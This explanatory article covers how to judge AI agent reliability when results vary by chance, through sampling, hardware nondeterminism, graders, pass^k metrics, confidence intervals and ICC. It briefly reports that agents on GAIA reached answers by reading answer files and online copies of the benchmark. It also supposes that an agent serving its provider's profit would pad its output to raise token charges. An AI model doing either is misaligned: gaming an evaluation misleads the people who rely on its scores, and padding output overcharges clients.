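# Judging the reliability of AI agents when task outcomes vary by chance

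## What is a client judging when an agent's results vary by chance?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It can search files, run code, query a database or issue a refund, then use the result to choose its next step. People and organisations give whole tasks to agents and often see only the finished result, and the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. A client therefore has to infer how reliable an agent is from results that vary partly by chance. Statistics helps separate a steady tendency from chance, and the economics of delegation helps because it studies employers who cannot see their workers' ability or effort.

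Suppose a software team asks a coding agent to change a class in Django, a Python web framework, so that a loop goes through a long list page by page. The agent finds the right file but inserts the new code in the wrong place and breaks the file's syntax. What can the team conclude about the agent from this failure?

The client is judging less than it seems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) records this failure alongside a second attempt by the same agent with the same settings. The two attempts matched for their first 93 tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time). At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt then searched a single file and ended in the broken patch. The second searched the whole directory, covered more of the code and put the change in the right place.

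The client is the person or organisation that delegates the task and bears the result (economists say "principal"). The agent is the model together with its surrounding software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word the same way. The provider is the company that runs the agent, sets its computing effort and collects the fee. A run is one attempt at one task. A task's success probability is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeated the task indefinitely. The agent's quality is its average success probability over the tasks the client cares about, so the same agent can have high quality for one client and low quality for another. The client wants to know the agent's quality but sees its observed success rate, and luck is the gap between the two. If an agent of quality 70% completes nine tasks out of ten, it has had 20 points of good luck.

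### Where the chance comes from

Chance enters first in the choice of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, sets how far the draw favours the highest score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy support agent with four possible next moves in a refund dispute. At temperature 1 it looks up the order with probability 64%, escalates to a human with 20%, asks a question with 14% and refuses with 2%. At temperature 0.5 the first figure rises to 87%. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the real one. In a chat, a different draw may change only the phrasing. In an agent the text becomes a command, the command brings back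 a result, and the model reads that result before its next step, so a small difference can grow into a different outcome.

The serving hardware adds variation that is unrelated to drawing tokens at random. Computers round their sums (with three significant digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250), so the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this affects a model's output. A provider processes many clients' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic and affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a pair of answers in which "know" led "have" by six percentage points in the first and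 trailed it by a hundredth of a point in the second.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the highest-scoring token. For the worst-affected model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation on that set disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. The 9-point figure is a poor guide to any current agent, because the models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and a client of one hosted service would not normally encounter all twelve combinations. There is also some dispute about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the scheduling of parallel threads, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on one chip gives exactly the same answer,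 which leaves changes in the batch as the main cause.

Results can also vary because the agent's environment changes. A database row may change between runs, a website may go down, or a search may return different documents. The machine on which the agent runs its commands can matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

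The mix of tasks an agent receives also varies by chance. An agent may succeed nine times in ten on one kind of task and five times in ten on another. If most tasks are the easier kind in March and the harder kind in April, the client sees the success rate fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

The last factor is the grader, which is the test, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. A model used as a grader can pass a piece of work once and fail the identical work the next time. Anthropic describes a different kind of error, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking and got the customer a better result, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure. More runs will average out inconsistent grading, but they won't correct a test that is wrong in the same way every time.

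### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which removes the random draw but leaves rounding, the websites, the mix of tasks and the grader as sources of variation. Both Django runs took place at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues also tested an agent built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview. Lowering its temperature from 1 to zero moved the median point at which two runs diverged from the 5th token to the 56th, but the runs still diverged. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable but leaves the same other sources of variation. As Hydari and Iqbal observe, it cannot keep a webpage unchanged or prevent a timeout.

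Setting the temperature to zero can also lower quality. The same DeepSWE-preview agent solved 31% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20% at zero, though a stronger model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference between its usual low temperature and zero. Some clients can't control the temperature at all. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, lists temperature in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that have no effect on that model, and it reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7.

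### One success rate, two different agents

If chance is there to stay, a client needs measures that take account of it. Three are in common use. Pass@1 is the probability of success in one run, pass@k the probability of at least one success in k runs of the same task, and pass^k (read "pass-hat-k") the probability that all k runs succeed, each averaged over tasks. For N tasks with success probabilities p₁ to p_N, and runs that are independent of each other:

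pass@1 = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

pass@k = (1/N) Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ)

pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ

Nobody observes the pᵢ directly, so Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the measures by running every task m times, counting the successes c, and calculating what would happen if k of those m runs were picked at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate of pass^k for one task is C(c, k)/C(m, k), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k). With 7 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%. Squaring the observed 70% would give 49%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

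Two agents with the same pass@1 can score very differently over five runs. For example, on a set of ten tasks, agent A might always solve seven and never solve the other three, while agent B solves each task with probability 0.7 on each run. Both have a pass@1 of 70%. A's pass^5 is also 70%, because it solves the same seven tasks every time, while B's is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. A's pass@5 is still 70%, because it fails the other three tasks on every run, while B's is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

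Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, likewise point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. The score is 1 for A and 0.16 for B, because A's results vary only from task to task and B's vary only between runs of the same task. Real agents show both kinds of variation, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents.

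Anthropic illustrates pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, with an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs and so passes three in a row with probability 0.75³, about 42%. That figure assumes a 75% chance of success on every task. An agent that always solves three-quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest also succeeds in 75% of runs, but its pass^3 is 75%.

Which agent is better depends on what the client can do about a failure. A shop that lets an agent decide refunds is better off with A, because it cannot take back a wrong refund and try again. Once it has learned which three kinds of request A gets wrong, it can send those to its staff. A programmer with a good automatic test is better off with B, because they can rerun each task until the test passes, which takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, runs on average. Without a trustworthy test, B is much less useful,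 because somebody has to check the attempts to find a good one. A client who sends every task once and cares only about the total number of failures has no reason to prefer either agent. That client also cannot tell them apart, however many different tasks it sends, unless it notices that certain kinds of task always fail. Repeating the same tasks would quickly show the difference.

### What a few results can support

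Suppose an agent has succeeded at 7 of 10 tasks drawn at random from the client's work. The standard error measures how much such a success rate would typically vary if the client drew ten new tasks and tried again. For a success rate p over n independent tasks, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 percentage points. Results may vary less if the client repeats the same ten tasks. Agent A, which always succeeds at the same seven, would score seven every time, while agent B, which has a 70% chance of success on each task, would still vary by 14.5 points. The formula also doesn't account for related tasks. Ten tickets about one faulty product are closer to one task than to ten, and Anthropic's guidance on the statistics of evaluations recommends computing the standard error over such clusters.

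A confidence interval expresses this chance variation as a range for the agent's true success rate. For 7 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs from about 40% to 89%. The 95% describes the method, which produces intervals that contain the true rate in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions. This range is wide enough to include both success rates that most clients would be glad to have and rates at which they would stop using the agent.

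The interval leaves out what the client knew beforehand. A prior belief includes this knowledge as the probability the client gives to each possible quality before seeing a result. The posterior belief is that probability after updating on the result. Suppose an agent is either strong, with a 90% success probability, or weak, with 50%, and the client thinks the two equally likely. A strong agent fails a task with probability 0.1 and a weak one with probability 0.5, so after one failure the client's belief that the agent is strong should fall from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. The posterior depends heavily on the prior. A client who started out 90% sure that the agent was strong should still be about 64% sure after the same failure.

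People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this outcome bias. They gave participants accounts of medical decisions and gambles that included everything the decision-maker had known at the time, and varied how things turned out. Participants rated the same decision as better thought out when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not count. A client is in a somewhat different position because it may see only the result, and then it is right to learn from it. But it would be a mistake to treat one result as conclusive, or to let it override a full record of the agent's steps when the client has one.

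### Low ability, low effort or bad luck

Luck makes an agent's quality hard to judge, but its effect shrinks as results accumulate. Two other obstacles do not shrink in that way. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) takes both from the economics of human labour markets. Hidden quality, which economists call adverse selection, means that the client cannot see how able an agent is before hiring it. Benchmark scores help, but are an uncertain guide to performance on real work. Hidden effort, or moral hazard, means that the client cannot see how much work or computing the agent or its provider put into the task. In the paper's model, the result is partly random even for a given ability and effort, and payment can depend only on the result.

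A task can fail because the agent wasn't capable enough, because the provider saved on computing, or because a capable and diligent agent had an unlucky run. More runs will show whether luck was the cause, but they may never distinguish a weak agent from a provider that cut back. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs with its full computing budget and in 50% when the provider quietly cuts that budget. A client who sees a 50% success rate over a thousand runs can all but rule out luck, but a weaker agent on a full budget would have produced the same record. The difference matters because a weak agent can be replaced, whereas stopping a provider from cutting corners requires changing what it gains by doing so. Providers can also gain from unnecessary work. Many charge by the token, and as Zhang and colleagues note, that gives an agent working for its provider's profit a reason to produce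 more text than the task needs.

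## How much do current agents vary from run to run?

A client can tell bad luck from low ability only if it knows how much an agent's results vary by chance. Researchers measure this by giving an agent the same tasks many times under the same conditions. They find that the total score changes only a little between rounds, even though the agent succeeds at many individual tasks in some rounds and fails at them in others.

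### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

The Django example comes from an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from software projects on GitHub. Automated tests graded each attempt. They ran each model in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. Each of the twelve set-ups attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the figures may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

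Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten rounds were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. With one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst round and 26.4% in its best. Many developers run each task only once before they publish a score, so a reported rise from 31% to 33% may be due to chance alone. In all six comparisons, the scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the model's usual temperature.

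For a client with a single task, the outcome depends on chance much more than these totals suggest. The coding model DeepSWE-preview, in a harness called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks in one run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved 63.5% in one run with a simpler harness. Over five runs, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so 27% had mixed results.

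The totals stay steady because lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out over 500 tasks. If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of success on every task, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.635 × 0.365/500), or 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.1 points, so its chance of success on many tasks must be close to 0% or 100%.

### From a different word to a different solution

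Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task begin to differ within about the first 1% of the text each run produces. As in the Django example, a different word can then lead to a different command, whose results affect every later step.

Runs that diverge early often still reach the same outcome. Devstral-2's runs diverged early too, but on about 73% of tasks all five had the same outcome. Early divergence explains how the same agent can reach opposite results, but it is a poor predictor of how often that will happen.

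Bjarnason and colleagues expect the effect to grow with the length of the task, because small differences have more steps in which to build up, but they did not test this. It is plausible, though a longer task also gives an agent more chances to notice and repair mistakes. Difficulty, which often increases with length, has no uniform effect on consistency. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model.

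### Stronger models on everyday tasks

The more recent *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or checking a bill. The tasks were based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, and most were set in folders full of realistic files, some of them out of date. Each model worked in up to five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort and attempted every task three times in each combination.

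OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score and passed 62.5% of its runs. It passed at least one of three runs in 75.1% of the combinations of task, harness and effort level, and all three in 48.8%.

Those figures would be very different if every task were equally hard for Astra. With an independent 62.5% chance of passing on each run, it would be expected to pass 94.7% of tasks at least once in three runs (1 − 0.375³) and 24.4% all three times (0.625³). The gap between the observed and equal-chance results is even wider for the two coding agents.

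| Agent | Runs per task | Passed in one run | Passed at least once | Passed every time | At least once, if all tasks were equally hard | Every time, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, everyday tasks | 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

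All three agents therefore fall between the two imaginary agents, A, which always fails the same tasks, and B, which fails at random. Each agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never, and on the rest its success varies by chance. Astra had mixed results in about 26% of combinations. The true share that varies by chance is somewhat higher, because three runs can happen to agree even when the success probability is well below 1. The 26% doesn't mean that 26 of the 100 tasks had mixed results, because a task may be steady in one harness and mixed in another.

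These figures imply that when Astra fails a task, a retry succeeds about 23% of the time, compared with 62.5% for runs overall. Three runs gave mixed results on 26.3% of tasks, and in each such case two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. Two runs of the same task therefore end differently in 26.3% × 2/3, or 17.5%, of cases. In half of those, or 8.8% of all cases, the failure comes first. Dividing 8.8% by the 37.5% of first runs that fail gives the 23%. After a success, Astra passes the same task again about 86% of the time.

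Part of this variation comes from the grader. The model GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of Astra's mixed results must therefore come from the grader giving different verdicts to identical or equally good work. The check is too small to show how much of the variation this explains.

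The grading is also strict, because a run passes only if it meets every criterion. In one task the agent had to choose a restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files it based the choice on. Out of 531 runs across all models, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they did not name the required files. A client who only needed the right restaurant would have counted almost all 531 runs as successes.

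Changes to an agent's set-up can affect its score more than chance does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of runs at its lowest effort level and 48.9% at its highest, though Astra gained only about 4 points from the same change and Gemini 4 Carbon lost about 4. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Among the coding agents, Devstral-2 fell from 63.5% to 34.9% when Bjarnason and colleagues moved it to R2E-Gym. By comparison, when Koc and colleagues repeated a whole round with the same model and harness, the score typically had a standard deviation of 2 points. A client who sees a 15-point drop over hundreds of similar tasks should suspect a change by the provider before blaming chance.

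### Measuring more than success and failure

An agent may also be unreliable in ways that repeated success rates miss. It might do well until somebody rewords the request, or finish the job at five times the usual cost. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, borrowed a broader notion of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four dimensions:

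- consistency, which is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions
- robustness, which is whether it copes when conditions change
- predictability, which is whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which in their narrow sense is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks, and τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk, limited to the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, tools that failed with a probability of 20%, and changes to the format of the data.

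The score for consistent outcomes, C, is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues calculate each task's score by dividing the variance of a single result, p̂(1 − p̂), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the quotient from 1. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A mistake in the variance in an early version of the study gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so the consistency figures in that version, which readers will still come across, are too low.

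The score describes the five observed runs and slightly overstates how consistent the agent will be in future runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is easier to interpret. For five runs it equals (1 − C)/2 × 5/4, where the factor of 5/4 excludes comparisons of a run with itself.

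Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. This means two runs of the same task ended differently about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% for the most consistent. In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals.

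Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders, which makes their work harder to audit. The time and money they used on the same task also varied, with a standard deviation of roughly 20% to 40% of the average, judging by the dashboard's scores for resource use.

Most agents coped well with failing tools, and eight of the 15 lost no measurable accuracy. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced accuracy more, with agents retaining between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. A success rate measured on carefully written instructions may therefore be too high for the requests that customers actually type.

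### How little reliability has risen

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability index. They leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but this index rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

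How the two trends compare depends partly on their scales. Accuracy on the dashboard runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability index runs from 0.69 to 0.87. Much of the index had little room to rise, because even weak agents scored close to 1 on robustness. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the worst agent's 0.31, and measured this way the progress looks much larger. The GAIA finding doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because the newest models gained accuracy there without any gain in reliability.

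The study's design also limits the findings. Each benchmark used a single harness, and the ShellBench and Devstral-2 results show how much the harness can affect outcomes. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The older models ran at temperature zero, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, ran at their providers' default settings because their temperature can't be set. This could make newer models look less consistent than older ones, although variation was no lower at temperature zero in the coding experiment.

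A further problem with GAIA was that agents could reach some of the answers. The folder with each task's files contained the correct answer, and agents that browsed the web went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The Princeton team closed these routes before the final version. This mattered because the study compares accuracy and consistency, and an agent that looks up the answer would appear to have both.

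### Does enough ability make an agent reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a client can't judge an agent's reliability from accuracy alone. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can still differ as agents A and B do, and a client can plan around failures only if they stay on the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

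The dashboard data are mixed on whether more accurate agents are also more reliable. Three agents have accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency scores are 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. Two runs of the same task disagreed about 28% of the time for the agent scoring 0.55 and 17% for the one scoring 0.73, a difference that can't be seen from their accuracies. Yet the four most accurate agents also have the four most consistent outcomes. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and the overall reliability index have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a perfect straight line.

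Much of that correlation comes from how the index measures predictability, so it is weaker evidence that reliability follows ability than it appears. The index uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result. An agent that reported 80% confidence on every task would score 0.48 on the study's scale if it solved 20% of its tasks and 0.84 if it solved 80%. Its score would rise with its accuracy, even though its stated confidence would still give no indication of which tasks it would fail.

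The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency alone is only 0.43. This figure is flawed because the formula for outcome consistency gives an agent that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest score for outcome consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible explanation is the formula, which gives a perfect consistency score to a small model that fails every time. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models only on tasks that both can sometimes solve.

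*SO-Arena* (2026) tests 18 models on choosing among listed options. Its measure of reliability includes whether a model keeps its answer when the options change order. The two most reliable models ranked sixth and eighth on performance. This is some evidence that more reliable models don't always perform better, though keeping an answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from completing a task with tools, as agents do.

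Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a new benchmark of 544 elementary questions, in text and images, that tests whether a model gets simple things right every time, including when the question changes slightly. In one, the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Because the questions are easy, a strong model that still fails occasionally would clearly have the ability to answer them but lack reliability. Google reports that leading models have made significant progress over six months, which suggests that this kind of reliability improves as models do. Like *SO-Arena*, though, the benchmark tests answers to questions and leaves out the long chains of actions in which agents' runs diverge.

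People who expect reliability to follow from ability are partly right, because an agent with a high average success rate has less room to be inconsistent. If an agent's average success probability is q, its probability of k successes in a row on the same task, averaged over tasks, must lie between qᵏ and q. Agents like B are at the lower limit and agents like A are at the upper. Astra's average is 62.5%, so its probability of three successes in a row could be from 24.4% to 62.5%, and is actually 48.8%. For an agent with an average of 95%, the range is only 85.7% to 95%.

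How much a client can rely on an average success rate depends on how often the agent has to get the task right. If each task is repeated 50 times, an agent with a 95% average could get every repetition right on anywhere from 7.7% to 95% of tasks. A client who wants the agent to run the same refund procedure unsupervised all week needs to know which end of that range the agent is closer to, and the average success rate doesn't show this.

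## How many trials does it take to tell quality from luck?

Benchmark studies give an agent hundreds of tasks, but a client may have only a few dozen results. Suppose a client draws 20 tasks at random from its work and gives each to an agent once, and the agent succeeds at 16. The observed success rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, called the normal approximation, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 62% to 98%. It assumes that observed success rates follow a bell curve, and it calculates the curve's width as if the true rate were 80%.

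The Wilson interval avoids the second assumption. It contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 16 successes in 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If the true rate were 58.4%, the standard error would be 11.0 points, and the observed 80% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true rate were 91.9%, the standard error would be 6.1 points, and 80% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval extends further below 80% than above it because observed rates vary more by chance when the true rate is near 50% than when it is near 100%.

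A Bayesian interval starts from a prior belief about the agent's success rate. A Beta distribution is a convenient prior because updating it only requires adding the number of successes to its first parameter and the number of failures to its second. Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Starting from that prior, 16 successes and 4 failures give an updated distribution, or posterior, of Beta(17, 5). The middle 95% of that distribution, from about 58% to 92%, is the Bayesian interval.

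The two intervals nearly coincide but mean different things. The Wilson interval's 95% describes roughly how often the method captures the true value over repeated experiments, not the probability that this particular agent's quality lies in the interval. The Bayesian interval does give that probability, so a client who accepts the prior should be 95% sure that the agent's quality lies between 58% and 92%. The same posterior gives a 41% chance that the quality is above 80% and a 5% chance that it is above 90%.

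These probabilities depend on the prior. If similar agents had usually succeeded about 60% of the time, the client might start from Beta(12, 8), which counts as much as 20 earlier tasks. The posterior would then be Beta(28, 12), with an average of 70%. This pull towards the record of similar agents is called shrinkage, and it matters most when a client compares many agents.

### Where the normal approximation fails

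The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the approximation on small ones in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks) and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 tasks, intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

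The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

The normal approximation is least accurate for agents that almost always succeed, which are the ones a client would most like to hire. If an agent's true quality is 80% and the client sends it 20 tasks, the exact probability that the normal interval contains the true quality is 92%, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. If the true quality is 97%, the normal interval misses it more than half the time. Such an agent has a 54% chance of succeeding at all 20 tasks, and the estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The Wilson interval for the same perfect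 record runs from 84% to 100%.

### More tasks or more runs?

With 100 runs, a client could test an agent on 100 tasks once each or on 20 tasks five times each. To compare the two plans, let pᵢ be the agent's success probability on task i. The variance of pᵢ across tasks is the between-task variance, b. The outcome of a single run of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of these variances over all tasks is the within-task variance, w.

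If the agent attempts a task T times, the average of those runs has variance b + w/T. The first term arises because the client happened to draw that task and not another. The second arises because runs of one task vary, and averaging T independent runs divides their variance by T. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks then divides the whole by n:

variance of the average score = b/n + w/(nT)

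With a budget of 100 runs, nT is 100 however the client divides them, so the second term is fixed. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so new tasks are better than repeated runs as long as they cost no more.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench show how much better. Two runs of the same task ended differently in 17.5% of cases. For a single task, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so w is half of 17.5%, or 0.088. A single run of a randomly chosen task has a total variance of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234, which leaves 0.147 for b. For an agent with these variances, four ways to allocate 100 runs compare as follows.

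| Plan | Standard error of the success rate | Equivalent number of tasks run once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 4.8 points | 100 |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 6.2 points | 62 |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 9.1 points | 29 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 12.5 points | 15 |

New tasks can cost money to prepare, because somebody may have to write each one and build a test for it. If preparing a task costs c and one run costs r, the best number of runs per task is √((w/b) × (c/r)). For Astra's variances and a task that costs ten times as much to prepare as to run, this comes to 2.4, so the client should run each task two or three times.

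Repeated runs are also the only way to learn more when no more tasks are available. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running each four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between runs. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, always choosing the likelier answer would turn each probability into 0 or 1. This would remove the within-task variance but triple the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which extra runs can't reduce.

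If the client cares only about a fixed list of tasks, such as the same 20 reports every month, it has no other tasks to generalise to, so b/n drops out and only w/(nT) remains. With Astra's variances, one run of each of the 20 tasks gives a standard error of 6.6 points, and five runs give 3.0. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the listed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, warns that the two can differ meaningfully and need different calculations.

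### Measuring consistency itself

A client who wants to know how consistent an agent is must repeat at least some tasks, because single runs cannot separate b from w. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = b/(b + w)

The ICC is 1 for agent A, which always succeeds at the same tasks, and 0 for agent B, which has the same chance of success on every task. For Astra on ShellBench, the ICC is about 0.63.

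Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 questions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest of the three levels to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The researchers follow a medical guideline that treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Both models are now old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current agents.

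An agent can have a low ICC even if its results seldom change from run to run. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the hardest questions, and two of its runs on the same question ended differently about 9% of the time. GPT-5 had a much higher ICC on the easiest questions, but its runs differed about 11% of the time. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed almost every question, which left little variation between questions. Two ICCs are therefore comparable only when the tasks are the same and the success rates are similar.

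For the same reason, the standard error of the difference is what shows whether a gain in accuracy is likely to be real. Mustahsan and colleagues write that a gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises, but this advice does not hold up. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, GPT-5 with search scored 77% with an ICC of 0.50, while GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an ICC of 0.74. GPT-5's lower consistency does not make its higher average doubtful.

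The study's formula for the standard error of a score, √(μ(1 − μ)/(nT)), where μ is the average score, also needs correcting because it treats all nT runs as independent. This contradicts the study's decomposition, in which b is divided only by n. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest questions, the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points either side of the score. The study's results table gives 8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the 53 question averages. A client who used the formula here would report a margin about six times too small.

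### How many runs does the ICC need?

Mustahsan and colleagues advise 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, based on how the estimated ICC falls as runs accumulate and then levels off. Most of the fall occurs because they estimate b as the variance of the task averages, which is b + w/T, as derived above. With two runs per task, that estimate includes half of the within-task variance. Subtracting w/T corrects it. Applying this correction to the published GAIA values gives the following.

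| Model and GAIA level | Published ICC, 2 runs | Corrected ICC, 2 runs | Corrected ICC, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, level 1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, level 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, level 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, level 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, level 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, level 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

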